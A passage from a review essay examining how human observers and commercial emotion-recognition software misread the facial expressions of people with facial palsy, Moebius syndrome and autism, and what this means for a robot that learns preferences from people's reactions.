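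Zhang and colleagues report that bias fell in both trained groups and that the groups did not differ significantly in bias or accuracy. The feedback therefore gave no clear benefit, which is a little discouraging because engineers train software in a similar way, by giving it the right answers.

Higher sociability ratings are mainly evidence of a higher *b*. If observers start out too harsh, raising all their ratings will bring the ratings closer to the truth on average. But it won't help observers distinguish an outgoing person from a shy one or recognize when an outgoing person is annoyed.

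Zhang and colleagues later tested whether training helps people recognize emotions in a much larger online study of 466 people. The trained group read advice not to rely on the face, imagined going on a date without being able to use facial expressions, and practiced naming emotions from pictures of body postures. The control group read general medical information, imagined using their faces on a date, and practiced on pictures of faces.

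Everyone then watched six clips, averaging about 20 seconds, in which a man and a woman with Moebius syndrome described events that had made them happy, sad or angry. After each clip, participants chose one of six emotions, rated its intensity and reported how much they had relied on the speaker's face, body language, gestures, tone of voice and words.

People who received the training said they relied less on the face and more on the body than the control group did, but they were no better at naming the emotions. The difference in accuracy was about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.09) and was not significant. On sadness, the trained group did slightly worse (d = 0.25). The researchers had publicly registered their prediction of better accuracy before collecting data, which makes the failure to find it more informative.

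The trained group did rate the emotions as more intense (d = 0.32), so they saw the speakers as less flat. But the training raised the intensity ratings by a similar amount whether or not the observer had chosen the right emotion. An observer who mistakes anger for happiness gets further from the truth by rating the happiness as strong. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the speakers how strongly they had felt, so the higher ratings may or may not have been more accurate, and they do not establish an increase in *a*.

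Both groups were right only 50–60% of the time, so it seems unlikely that the control group was already as accurate as people can be on this task, as the researchers suggest it may have been. Their suggestion that the practice pictures were too simple to prepare people for the clips is more plausible, because an actress without facial palsy posed for the pictures, while the people in the clips were describing their own lives. The researchers also count the control group's practice on faces as a limitation, but it should if anything have made the training look better by comparison.

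What the participants said they relied on suggests another explanation. Those who relied more on the speaker's words tended to name the emotions more accurately (a correlation of 0.45), and those who relied more on the face tended to do worse (-0.31). The training moved people's attention from the face to the body but didn't increase their attention to the words, and its exercises did not cover speech.

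These correlations don't prove that listening to the words caused the better answers. More conscientious participants might have listened more closely and also taken more care over everything else. But conscientiousness would not easily explain why people who relied on the face did worse. Relying on tone of voice and on body cues correlated with higher intensity ratings (0.40 and 0.38). Perhaps observers used the words to identify the emotion, and the voice and body to judge its strength.

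It is also unclear how long the effects of such training last. The abstract of an earlier version, *Web-Based Sensitivity Training for Interacting with Facial Paralysis*, mentions a second study in which the effects had disappeared after two months. In the published version, the researchers say that privacy settings prevented the planned follow-up, and they report no long-term results.

### Training the speaker instead

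Another approach is to teach people with facial palsy to compensate more. In one workshop, five teenagers with Moebius syndrome learned to use more gestures and other alternatives to facial expression. According to Zhang and colleagues, observers who coded the teenagers' conversations with people without the syndrome saw more rapport after the workshop than before. Both the teenagers and their conversation partners gestured more, became more expressive, and fidgeted and repeated themselves less. The decrease in fidgeting and repetition was larger in the partners, who had not taken the workshop.

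Zhang and colleagues infer that some of the social difficulty comes from other people's discomfort or uncertainty. This would also help explain why adults with Moebius syndrome can report lower social competence without being less satisfied with their lives. But five teenagers are too few to show how large the benefit is or who would get it. Rapport also measures how well a conversation goes, and two people can get on very well while one misjudges what the other wants.

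Only part of this benefit could carry over to a robot that learns from people's reactions, because the robot gains nothing from feeling more comfortable. Larger gestures could help if the robot can interpret them, but it would be unreasonable to expect people to take a course in gesturing to get household devices such as automated curtains to work properly.

### Where the information is

Even the untrained observers in the online study chose the right emotion more than half the time on average, compared with about 17% expected from guessing among six options. In a 2017 conference poster, *Emotion Recognition, Mimicry and Reactions to Facial Paralysis*, Estill and Bogart likewise report that people could recognize emotions without seeing normal facial expressivity. The speakers gave observers usable information, but observers who relied most on the face tended to miss it.

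Words may be the best guide to the thoughts and feelings of people without facial palsy too. Zaki (2009) describes two earlier studies in which observers who had only a person's words inferred what that person thought and felt about as accurately as observers who also had the video, though he cautions that the methods may limit what these studies can show. If words are the best guide, relying mainly on the face is a mistake with anyone, and the consequences are most obvious for people with Moebius syndrome.

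Familiarity can also help. Another study titled *Living with Moebius syndrome*, which examined people's experiences, found that some had developed their own systems of non-verbal communication with people close to them. A friend may have learned that a certain tilt of the head means "yes, please", but a stranger would not know this. A system like EMPATHIC could not use such signals because it applies one mapping to everyone.

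Most of the evidence that strangers can read people with still faces comes from people who were telling a story or answering an interviewer's questions. They had a listener, and the topic often revealed whether the experience had been good or bad. Someone alone at home has less reason to communicate. The woman who wakes to daylight may be pleased without speaking or gesturing, and then her still face is the only reaction the robot can record.

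## Emotion software and the smiles of people with facial palsy

Surgeons who operate on paralyzed faces have tested programs that turn a video of a face into emotion scores. A reaction-based learner could use the same kind of software. The surgeons wanted a faster way to judge whether an operation had improved a patient's smile than having a panel of strangers rate every patient. Their studies give the best available figures on how such software scores a lopsided smile. They show less clearly whether the software misjudges what patients enjoy, because most of the patients were smiling on request.

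### From a video to a score

Two commercial programs appear in this research, Affdex, from the company Affectiva, and FaceReader, from Noldus. Both detect movements of the face and then convert the movements into emotions. Bishay, Preston and colleagues (2022), in *AFFDEX 2.0*, describe how a recent version of Affdex does this. The program finds the face in each frame, tracks the eye corners, nose tip and chin, and rescales the image to a standard size. Neural networks then estimate whether each of 20 facial movements is present, most of them standard action units. Finally, the program calculates a score for each of seven emotions as a weighted sum, which it then normalizes:

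emotion score = w₁ × movement₁ + w₂ × movement₂ + … + w₂₀ × movement₂₀

Some of the weights are negative. For example, a furrowed brow, lowered lip corners and pressed lips raise the anger score, while a raised brow or a smile lowers it. If the program detects none of the seven emotions, it labels the face neutral.

Trained coders marked the movements in about 41,000 videos of people watching advertisements, and the networks learned to detect them from these videos. The weights follow a coding manual that links combinations of movements to emotions. Nobody in this process asks the people in the videos what they felt. Bishay and colleagues report accuracy separately by age, ethnicity, gender and glasses, but not for people with facial palsy.

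### Lopsided smiles and still faces

Suppose a woman with paralysis on the left side of her face smiles at a joke. The right corner of her mouth rises and the left stays still. AFFDEX 2.0 has a "smirk" category for this movement.

Engineers at Affectiva wanted to detect smirks because many viewers who found an advertisement unfunny, or doubted its message, smiled with one side of the mouth (Sénéchal, Turcot and el Kaliouby, 2017, *Smile or Smirk?*). The engineers therefore treated symmetrical smiles as happiness and asymmetrical ones as skepticism. Their detector runs the same classifier on each frame and on its mirror image. A symmetrical smile gives the same result both times, and the more the two results differ, the more likely the smile is a smirk.

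They knew that some people's mouths are naturally uneven, so the detector looks for asymmetry that clearly starts and stops. This should protect someone whose mouth always droops on one side, but it doesn't protect the woman who laughed at the joke, because her asymmetry starts and stops with her smile.

A palsied smile can also receive negative scores for other reasons. After an injury, the facial nerve sometimes regrows along the wrong paths, so muscles tighten when they shouldn't. In some of these patients, the affected side pulls the corner of the mouth down during a smile, and AFFDEX 2.0 counts a lowered lip corner toward anger. Sagging tissue may have a similar effect. Dorante, Kollar and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing Emotional Expression as an Outcome Measure After Face Transplant*, found high sadness scores in the first year after a transplant, which they attribute to drooping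 tissue and weak muscle tone. They had already set each patient's resting face to zero, so calibration may not fully remove the problem.

It is difficult to say how much each of these contributes to a particular patient's score because, as *Measuring facial mimicry* points out, Affectiva doesn't disclose exactly how its algorithm works. But symmetry seems to matter in other software too. The University of Jena's *Probing Bias in Facial Expression AI* reports that symmetry significantly skewed the predictions of leading models when researchers tested them on healthy people and patients with facial palsy.

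Moebius syndrome should produce a different error. If neither side of the face moves, the software has no uneven smile to mistake for contempt, and AFFDEX 2.0 would report a neutral face even when the person is delighted. (A mouth that looks downturned at rest might still get a constant sadness score.) In the formula for observers' errors, stillness brings *a*, the multiplier on the person's feeling, close to zero. A lopsided smile could even make *a* negative if it becomes more uneven the more pleased the person is, because the software might then record a delighted person as contemptuous.

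This prediction for Moebius syndrome is based on the software's design, and little evidence exists to test it. *Artificial Intelligence in Facial Palsy Treatment* (Müller, Pfister and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 studies, of which 20 explicitly focused on one-sided palsy and only eight covered both one-sided and two-sided palsy.

### The emotionality quotient

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2019), Dusseldorp, Guarin and colleagues used emotion detection software to score smiles before and after surgery. Their "emotionality quotient" gives the probability of joy during a smile alongside the probability of negative emotions such as disgust and contempt. The two numbers are not divided, so a score of 15/−60 means 15% joy and 60% negative emotion.

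Ten people without palsy smiled on request and scored 100/0, with almost no variation. Thirty patients with one-sided palsy had a median score of 15/−60 before surgery to restore the smile and 84/0 afterwards. The software classed most of the emotion in the typical patient's attempted smile as negative before surgery, and almost none of it afterwards.

However, patients' scores varied widely. Before surgery, the middle half of the joy scores spanned 73 percentage points. Scores can only range from 0 to 100%, so the top quarter of patients must have scored at least 73% joy. After surgery, the middle half spanned 28 points, so the bottom quarter still scored 72% or less. Adding a fixed amount to the software's joy score for everyone with palsy would therefore overcorrect for some people and undercorrect for others.

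The researchers also found that among 61 patients before surgery, those whom laypeople rated as more disfigured tended to get higher negative-emotion scores from the software. The correlation was 0.516, which means the two measures share about 27% of their variation. Among 134 patients after surgery, the quotient did not correlate with how far the corner of the mouth moved. A wide smile can still be uneven, and unevenness may matter more. In *Three Parameters Impact the Perception of Smile Asymmetry* (2024), symmetry predicted whether human raters recognized a smile and what emotion they perceived.

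### FaceReader before and after treatment

Boonipat and colleagues (2020) used FaceReader on eight people without palsy and 15 patients who had a muscle transplant powered by a nerve graft from the other side of the face. *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Facial Palsy* (Elsherbini, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2026) reports the following changes in the software's output for posed smiles.

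| Signal | Before surgery | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 13% | 42% |
| Neutral | 57% | 37% |
| Sad | 15% | 9% |

The changes in the happy and neutral signals were statistically significant, but the change in sadness was not. The comparison group's smiles scored only 53% happy, so the patients' smiles came fairly close to theirs after surgery.

FaceReader mostly classified these patients' smiles before surgery as neutral, whereas the smiles in the emotionality quotient study mostly scored as negative. The software could explain part of this difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the two studies also used different patients and different measures. *A Critical Assessment and Review of Artificial Intelligence in Facial Paralysis Analysis* warns that the databases used to train emotion software can greatly alter its output. A robot might therefore interpret the same smile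 differently depending on which program its manufacturer had licensed.

FaceReader's happiness score closely follows clinicians' ratings of smiles. In a study of 63 patients by Kollar and colleagues, also described by Elsherbini and colleagues, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with a standard clinical grade, and the software's measure of how strongly the lip corners pulled had a correlation of 0.74 with the same grade. The happiness score therefore seems to be much like a grade for how well the mouth moves.

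Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, found that patients' facial symmetry and well-being can improve while their scores from emotion software do not. They used botulinum toxin, which weakens the muscles it reaches, to treat 11 patients whose facial muscles were overactive after palsy. Three weeks later, the patients' faces moved more symmetrically, and the patients reported better social well-being and more satisfaction with their looks. The patients also posed seven emotions on request before and after treatment, and none of their FaceReader scores changed significantly.

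The researchers suggest the toxin made expressions more even but also smaller, and FaceReader bases its scores on how much the muscles move. With 11 patients and no control group, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. Still, their explanation fits how the software works, and it would apply to anyone whose feelings produce only small facial movements.

### A smile on request

A patient who smiles because a surgeon asks her to may be bored or worried about the operation. When the software scores her smile as 15% joy and 60% negative emotion, it fails to detect the smile she intended, but nobody knows whether it is wrong about her mood. The ten people without palsy were also following an instruction, and the software scored their smiles as 100% joy. Their scores are no better as evidence of how they felt than the patients' scores are.

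The software probably misreads smiles of real pleasure as well as posed ones, since a muscle that can't lift the corner of the mouth on request because its nerve is dead won't lift it for a joke either. The size of the error could be quite different, though. Dusseldorp (2023), in *Objective Assessment of Successful Smile Reanimation*, distinguishes the voluntary smile, which people use socially, from the spontaneous smile that expresses joy. Surgery may restore one better than the other.

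He and his colleagues tested this by showing humorous videos to nine people without palsy and 39 patients who had received a muscle transplant. Elsherbini and colleagues report that the median scores depended heavily on which nerve powered the new muscle.

| Group | Joy | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| No palsy | 100% | 0% |
| Graft from the facial nerve on the other side | 82% | 0% |
| Both nerves | 10% | 24% |
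| Nerve to a chewing muscle | 0% | 48% |

This is closer to what a preference learner would face, since the patients had something to enjoy. A joke activates the facial nerve on the healthy side, and the graft can carry that signal across. Amusement doesn't naturally activate the chewing nerve in the same way. If the patients in the last group found the videos about as funny as everyone else did, the software badly misread them. To confirm that, the researchers would need each patient's own rating of how funny the videos were.

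Elsherbini and colleagues conclude that nerve grafts from the other side of the face yield "the highest degree of spontaneous joy". The scores don't support that wording, because they only show which patients' faces the software classified as joyful. There is no reason to think that the choice of nerve affects how funny a patient finds a joke.

### Predicting an impression and measuring a feeling

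The surgeons generally had a more modest aim. Müller and colleagues' review of facial palsy software describes emotion programs as a way to automate layperson assessments, which estimate how a patient's face looks to a stranger. These estimates are useful because patients deal with strangers every day. If strangers tend to find a patient's smile sour, a low joy score is accurate for this purpose, even if the patient is happy.

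The software's makers and users compare it to human observers. In 2017, Affectiva's *Emotion AI 101* described the company's vision as software that can "detect emotion just the way humans do". *Eye gaze and facial displays of emotion during emotional film clips* interprets an Affdex score as the likelihood that a human assessor would see that emotion. For FaceReader, *Dynamics of autonomic nervous system responses and facial expressions to odors* cites an average agreement of 87% with human observers, and a correlation of 0.79 between the happiness score and activity in a cheek muscle. Neither figure shows how well the software's scores match what people felt. A program that agreed perfectly with observers would still underestimate both happiness and sadness in people with severe palsy, as strangers tend to.

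It is also unclear how well the software predicts people's impressions. The correlation of 0.516 is between laypeople's ratings of disfigurement and the software's scores for negative emotion, but a layperson can notice that a face is badly paralyzed and still recognize that the person is pleased. A better test would be to ask laypeople which emotions they saw in the same smiles. The correlation is still a problem for a preference learner, because it suggests that the software tends to attribute more displeasure to people whose palsy is more noticeable.

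All 35 studies in Müller and colleagues' review were retrospective, and only five were validation studies. Müller and colleagues recommend using only the neutral and happy states until researchers have validated the others. This seems wise, since Dorante and colleagues found that FaceReader reliably detected only happiness, even in healthy people. Müller and colleagues also recommend asking patients to pose, partly because spontaneous smiles take longer to set up. Posed smiles make sense for comparing operations, but future studies that use them may not reveal much more about enjoyment. Elsherbini and colleagues, who reviewed 13 studies, criticize the field for small samples from single hospitals and warn that software may be systematically inaccurate if its training data leave out some severities of palsy.

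A preference learner would instead need to be validated against people's own reports or choices. Suppose a woman with one-sided palsy has always enjoyed waking to daylight, and then has successful surgery. The score for her smile when the curtains open might go from 15/−60 to 84/0, like that of the median patient. Her surgeon could reasonably call that a success, but a robot that learned her preferences from these scores would wrongly infer that she used to hate having the curtains open and now loves it.

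## Autistic expressions: how they differ and how observers and software read them

Unlike people with facial palsy, autistic people can generally move all their facial muscles, so when a stranger or robot misreads an autistic person's face, the reason is more likely to be how the person moves it or what the observer expects to see. Researchers have measured these movements in detail and tested how well other people and software interpret them. In some tests, observers read autistic people's expressions less accurately than non-autistic people's, and in others more accurately.

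### How posed expressions differ

Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, recorded 25 autistic adults and 26 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ. Each person posed anger, happiness and sadness in two ways, 16 times per emotion each way. In one, they followed a series of beeps to move from a neutral face into the expression and back. In the other, they showed the emotion while saying "my name is Jo and I'm a scientist". This produced 4,896 recordings. The researchers asked everyone to imagine the emotion as strongly as they could and to think about what their own genuine expression looked like.

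An iPhone projected about 30,000 invisible dots onto each face, and software converted the pattern into the strength of 44 movements, each scored from 0 to 1. These movements resemble action units. The researchers also measured how smoothly people's faces moved. Autistic people's faces may differ slightly in shape from other people's, for example in the width of the mouth, which could distort that measurement, so the researchers first transferred every recording to the same digital face.

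Their statistical model also included each person's score on an alexithymia questionnaire. The autistic group averaged 62 on a scale from 20 to 100, and the non-autistic group averaged 43, so without these scores the researchers could easily have attributed an effect of alexithymia to autism. The table gives the main differences that remained.

| Emotion | Autistic participants did less of this | Autistic participants did more of this |
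|---|---|---|
| Anger | Lowering the eyebrows | Raising the upper lip; turning the mouth down (silent version) |
| Happiness | Raising the corners of the mouth, lifting the cheeks, narrowing the eyes | Puckering or rounding the lips, puffing the cheeks |
| Sadness | Turning the mouth down (early in the spoken version) | Raising the upper lip |

The groups differed most when expressing happiness. At the peak of the silent expressions, 20 of the 44 movements differed for happiness, two for anger and one for sadness. When the researchers averaged over the whole spoken sentence, only five movements differed for happiness. Raising the corners of the mouth was not one of them, although the autistic group smiled less at the start. Talking moves everyone's mouth, which may have hidden some of the difference.

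The autistic participants' smiles would look less sincere by the common rule that a genuine smile raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes. But that rule comes from research on non-autistic people, and Keating and colleagues point out that autistic people's genuine smiles may involve the muscle around the eyes less. A robot that used the rule to ignore polite smiles might also ignore an autistic user's genuine ones.

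Anger could cause a similar problem. In Feng, Ma and de Sa's study of generated pictures, a lowered brow was the best facial sign that someone disliked a picture. Software that depends on the eyebrows may miss an autistic person's displeasure if she shows it mainly with her mouth. AFFDEX 2.0 might do somewhat better because it counts both a furrowed brow and lowered lip corners as signs of anger.

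Keating and colleagues also expected autistic people's faces to move more jerkily, because earlier studies had found this for their arms, heads and whole bodies. They found jerkier movement only around the mouth and nose, when participants expressed anger silently. When participants expressed happiness silently, parts of the autistic participants' eyebrows moved more smoothly than other people's, probably because those parts moved less. The groups did not differ in jerkiness while speaking.

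These are all differences between averages. The autistic participants also varied more from one another than the non-autistic participants did, so many of them probably didn't pose happiness or anger the way the table describes.

### Consistent and distinct expressions

An unusual expression doesn't have to cause errors. If a woman always shows anger with her mouth and never with her eyebrows, a learner that has watched her long enough could learn to look at her mouth. It will have more trouble if her angry face changes from day to day or looks much like her happy one.

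Keating and colleagues measured both of these properties. Precision is how consistently a person repeats their expression of the same emotion. To calculate it, the researchers averaged each movement over a recording and measured how much that average varied across the 16 attempts. Differentiation is how distinct a person's expression of one emotion is from their expression of another. For anger and happiness:

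differentiation = average over all movements of | strength when angry − strength when happy |

Suppose, as a made-up example, that only two movements are measured. When one woman goes from angry to happy, the strength of her smile rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and that of her frown falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The differences are 0.6 and 0.4, so her differentiation is their average, 0.5. Another woman's smile rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and her frown falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so her differentiation is 0.2. A camera that makes small errors in measuring each movement will confuse the second woman's expressions much more often.

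People with more alexithymia had less distinct expressions of anger and happiness. While speaking, they smiled more when posing anger and turned their mouths down more when posing happiness. The researchers used a machine-learning method to rank how well alexithymia and autistic traits predicted how distinct the two expressions were. In this analysis, only alexithymia was a useful predictor, in both the spoken and the silent versions. The researchers ran it because they had already noticed the pattern in their data, so other researchers need to repeat it with new participants.

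Earlier studies had found less distinct expressions in autistic children. Researchers attributed this to autism, but most research of this kind did not account for alexithymia, which may have caused the effect. Keating and colleagues' results suggest that autism affects which movements a person uses to express emotions, while alexithymia affects how distinct those expressions are from one another. Their study had only 51 participants, and the groups' alexithymia scores differed greatly, so their model can't separate the two influences very precisely.

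A companion study, *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism* (Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook, 2026), found no difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in how consistent or distinct their felt emotions were, after accounting for alexithymia. So the unusual expressions seem to arise between feeling an emotion and showing it, and probably don't come from confused feelings.

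### When nobody asks for an expression

When a robot opens the curtains, the person's expression is spontaneous, and people may control spontaneous expressions through different nerve pathways from posed ones. Keating and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to spontaneous expressions, and that autistic and non-autistic people may differ more in their posed expressions than in their spontaneous ones.

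Dominic Trevisan and colleagues published a meta-analysis of studies of autistic people's facial expressions in 2018. *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments* (2021), a review of research that measured expressions with software, summarizes the finding that autistic people show spontaneous expressions less often and for less time, and that their expressions are less accurate and lower in quality. The size of these differences depended on participants' age and intellectual functioning, and on how the researchers measured expressions. Autistic people's expressions were closer to typical when a researcher prompted them.

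"Accurate" and "quality" here mostly describe how well an expression matches what non-autistic people expect. Frequency and duration are simpler measures, and they matter more for the robot. If an autistic woman smiles at the daylight on fewer mornings than a non-autistic woman who likes it just as much, a robot that expects a smile will count the additional mornings without one as evidence that she doesn't care about the daylight.

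Keating and colleagues' measurements mostly add detail to these findings. The meta-analysis combined many ways of measuring expressions, including observers' opinions about whether a face looked odd. The motion recordings show which movements might make a face look odd, at least in posed expressions. The autistic participants moved some parts of the face less and other parts more, so a single score for "expressiveness" can mislead.

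The two sources agree less about posing. The meta-analysis found smaller differences when participants made an expression on request. But Keating and colleagues cite an earlier study by Faso, Sasson and Pinkham in which observers had more trouble recognizing autistic people's happiness only when it was posed, not when the researchers had evoked it. So it isn't safe to assume that posing always makes the difference look smaller or always makes it look larger.

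Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, showed children emotional videos and used software to measure their spontaneous expressions directly. According to the 2021 review, 17 autistic children and 17 others differed only in how much neutral expression the software detected. Across both groups, the amount of expression was linked to alexithymic traits but not to autistic ones. With so few children, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in a particular emotion.

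Averages can also hide opposite patterns. *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production* (2022) used software to group adults by how they reacted to emotional pictures. Some of the autistic adults showed stronger expressions than usual to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The study found no evidence that autistic people made more expressions that didn't fit the picture. If one autistic person reacts very strongly and another hardly at all, their average may look typical, but a reaction model built for typical people would overestimate how strong the first person's preferences are and underestimate the second's.

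A person can also be expressive and still hard to read. Sheppard and colleagues (2016) filmed autistic and non-autistic people as they heard a joke, waited, listened to a story or received compliments. Non-autistic viewers watched the clips without sound and guessed which of the four had happened. Their guesses were less accurate for the autistic people, although viewers found them as expressive as the others in three of the four situations. *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably and Having a Mind That Is Difficult to Read?* (2019) concludes that the autistic people's reactions were easier to misinterpret, and that a lack of expression doesn't explain the result.

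This experiment is unusually close to what a reaction-based learner does, because the viewers had to infer what had caused a spontaneous reaction. The robot has the advantage of not having to infer the cause, since it has just opened the curtains itself. But it still has to work out whether the woman's reaction means she is pleased, and it may not be able to, even though her face is active.

### Reliving happiness, sadness and anger

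Most of these studies compare expressions without checking that the autistic and non-autistic people felt equally strong emotions. Foster, Dunn and colleagues checked this in *Discrepancies between feeling and expressing*. They filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults describing events in their own lives that had made them mildly or strongly happy, sad or angry. The speakers rated how strongly they felt the emotion as they relived it, and the two groups gave similar ratings.

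The researchers then showed short, silent clips of the speakers' faces to 379 non-autistic observers, who named each emotion and rated its intensity. Observers recognized happiness more accurately in the non-autistic speakers, but sadness and anger more accurately in the autistic speakers. They also rated the autistic speakers' sadness and anger as more intense. Telling half the observers who was autistic made little difference, so the label alone probably didn't cause these judgments.

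The smaller, puckered smiles in Keating and colleagues' recordings could explain why observers missed some of the happiness. It's harder to explain why they were better at recognizing sadness and anger. The autistic speakers may have shown these emotions more clearly, but observers would also get these scores if autistic faces simply looked gloomier to them.

Suppose some observers can't read silent faces at all and just guess. They call 50% of the non-autistic clips happy, 25% sad and 25% angry. They find the autistic faces gloomier, so they call 20% of those clips happy, 40% sad and 40% angry. Their scores would be as follows.

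| True emotion | Correct for non-autistic speakers | Correct for autistic speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 50% | 20% |
| Sadness | 25% | 40% |
| Anger | 25% | 40% |

These observers appear to recognize sadness and anger better in autistic people, but they can't tell emotions apart in anyone. If each emotion appears equally often, they are right about a third of the time for both groups. In the formula for observers' errors, *a* is zero for everyone and *b* is lower for autistic people, which means a general bias towards seeing displeasure in them.

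The real observers probably did better than this, but a milder bias of the same kind could explain part of the result. Counting the mistakes as well as the correct answers would show whether it does. If observers often called happy autistic people sad or angry, their higher scores for sadness and anger would be much less impressive.

Foster and colleagues also analyzed the expressions with iMotions software. The software more often classified mild expressions as neutral when the speaker was autistic and as positive when the speaker was not. The speakers' own reports did not differ, so a learner that used these classifications would tend to record weaker reactions from autistic people who felt just as much.

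That doesn't necessarily mean the software was more accurate for the non-autistic speakers. People sometimes smile while describing something mildly annoying, and classifying such a smile as pleasure would be an error. To judge the software's accuracy, researchers would need to know how often it classified expressions as positive when speakers were reliving happiness, and how often when they were reliving sadness or anger.

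Human observers therefore saw some autistic expressions as more intense, while the software classified more as neutral. Training the software on ordinary people's judgments to correct it might replace one error with another. The software might then label an autistic woman's mild pleasure as sadness instead of indifference.

### Three studies that seem to disagree

Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, photographed 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing six emotions. The adults posed once in the ordinary way, once so that an experimenter could guess the emotion, and once while watching their own faces on a camera. The viewers, 14 autistic and 13 non-autistic, saw each photograph for 0.8 seconds and chose which of the six emotions it showed.

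Viewers correctly identified the emotion in 54% of the non-autistic pictures and 51% of the autistic ones, a small but statistically significant gap. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The gap was largest for happiness. When people posed in the ordinary way, non-autistic viewers recognized 88% of the non-autistic happy faces and 67% of the autistic ones, but they recognized sadness slightly more often in autistic faces than in non-autistic ones (52% against 44%). The overall test did not find that the gap varied reliably between emotions, so the figures for individual emotions are only suggestive.

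Trying to communicate and watching one's own face each helped the two groups about equally. Brewer and colleagues therefore argue that the autistic people's difficulty didn't come from failing to see the point of expressions or from poor awareness of their own faces. They conclude that autistic people have a different mental picture of what an emotion looks like.

*Non-Autistic People Accurately Recognize Autistic People's Emotional Expressions* (Lampi, 2023) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its five studies, with 1,188 participants in total, non-autistic participants generally recognized autistic people's posed expressions better than non-autistic people's. Lampi argues that this rules out different mental pictures as the reason for misunderstandings in live conversation. Rebecca Brewer and Geoffrey Bird, who both worked on the 2015 study, also co-wrote the related journal article,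 *Non-autistic adults can recognize posed autistic facial expressions* (Lampi, Brewer and colleagues, 2023), so the disagreement is not between two rival groups of researchers.

Lampi's conclusion seems too strong. The results are good evidence that autistic people can produce recognizable expressions when asked. But a person may know what a happy face looks like and still not make one when she is happy.

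In *Do you feel me?* (2024), Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues at Brunel University showed 81 adults from the general population videos of people telling stories about their own lives. The narrators had rated how intense their emotion was at each moment, and the viewers continuously rated how emotional they thought the narrator was. The researchers then calculated how closely each viewer's ratings correlated with the narrator's.

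Viewers usually followed the autistic narrators' feelings well, though not quite as closely as the non-autistic narrators' when the story was happy or sad. For sad stories, the average correlation was 0.91 with non-autistic narrators and 0.86 with autistic ones. For happy stories, it was 0.87 and 0.78. The researchers found no significant difference for anger, fear or neutral stories. Viewers were also equally good at naming the emotion in both groups.

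The viewers also marked on a drawing of a body where they felt something and how strongly. On a scale from 0 to 10, their sensations during angry stories averaged 0.91 when the narrator was autistic and 0.59 when the narrator was not. For frightening stories, the averages were 0.95 and 0.55. These sensations were weak, but the difference fits Foster and colleagues' finding that autistic anger looked more intense to observers.

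| Study | What people did | What viewers received | How researchers scored them | Result for autistic people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues | Posed emotions | Photographs | Correct choice out of six | Slightly worse |
| Lampi | Posed emotions | Posed expressions | Recognition accuracy | Generally better |
| Foster and colleagues | Relived events | Silent video of the face | Correct emotion, judged intensity | Worse for happiness, better for sadness and anger |
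| Cheang and colleagues | Told stories | Video of the narrator telling the story | Correlation with the narrator's ratings | Worse for happiness and sadness; no difference in naming the emotion |

### How the methods could produce the disagreement

Posing an expression is partly a test of acting, because the person is trying to make a face that others will recognize. Keating and colleagues report that Lampi's observers saw the autistic expressions as more intense, which could have made them easier to recognize. If the autistic participants followed the instructions more energetically, or had more practice at making expressions on purpose, they could do better than non-autistic people in this task and still be harder to read at home.

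People who relive an event while describing it feel some of the real emotion again and have less reason to perform, but their expressions are also harder for observers to read. *Posed vs. Genuine Facial Emotion Recognition and Expression in Autism* (2021) describes a study in which both people and software labeled posed emotions more accurately than spontaneous ones. The software was more accurate than people on the posed expressions but not on the spontaneous ones. A company that tests its software on posed faces could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will read anyone at home, autistic or not.

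A story gives viewers much more information. Someone describing a wedding or a funeral largely reveals which emotion to expect, which may be why viewers in Cheang and colleagues' study named emotions equally well for both kinds of narrator. The face and voice might still help viewers judge how the feeling rises and falls from moment to moment, so the different scores in that study don't necessarily conflict.

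The choice of faces probably matters at least as much. Cheang and colleagues filmed only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators. Their ten clips included one for each of four emotions and a neutral event from each kind of narrator. The difference in happiness therefore comes from comparing one autistic person's happy story with one non-autistic person's. The non-autistic narrator might have been easier to follow for reasons unrelated to autism, such as a clearer voice or a more dramatic story.

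Adding viewers doesn't solve this problem. With 1,188 participants, Lampi could measure very precisely how well people recognized one collection of faces, but if that collection included a few unusually poor non-autistic actors, the result would still reflect those actors rather than non-autistic people in general. Lampi considers why the non-autistic people's expressions were recognized less accurately. Brewer and colleagues' collection had only 27 posers, and all 12 non-autistic posers were men, although leaving out the autistic women's pictures did not change the results.

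Researchers also have to decide which moment of an expression to use. Brewer and colleagues used a single frame from the end of each posed expression, just before the person relaxed. A single frame leaves out timing. Timing might help a viewer interpret an unfamiliar expression, or it might make the expression look stranger. In Keating and colleagues' recordings, some differences appear only early in an expression, so a frame from the end would miss them.

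Finally, the scoring methods measure different abilities. When correct choices are counted, observers can score higher just because they tend to see anger, as in the example with the guessing observers. A correlation doesn't have this problem, because a viewer who rates every moment two points too high gets the same correlation as one who gets the level right. In the formula, the correlation depends on how large *a* is compared with the noise, and doesn't depend on *b*. It therefore can't be used to tell whether viewers generally underestimate how happy autistic people are.

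Keating and colleagues used another scoring method when they tested how well people recognized emotions in animated dots that traced actors' faces. Participants rated each face from 0 to 10 for anger, happiness and sadness. Their score was the rating for the correct emotion minus the average of the other two. Someone who rated an angry face 8 for anger, 7 for sadness and 5 for happiness would score 8 − 6 = 2. Someone who rates every face high for anger gains little over the whole test, because those ratings lower their scores on happy and sad faces. Scoring observers this way on autistic and non-autistic people's expressions could help settle whether they really recognize anger better when the person expressing it is autistic.

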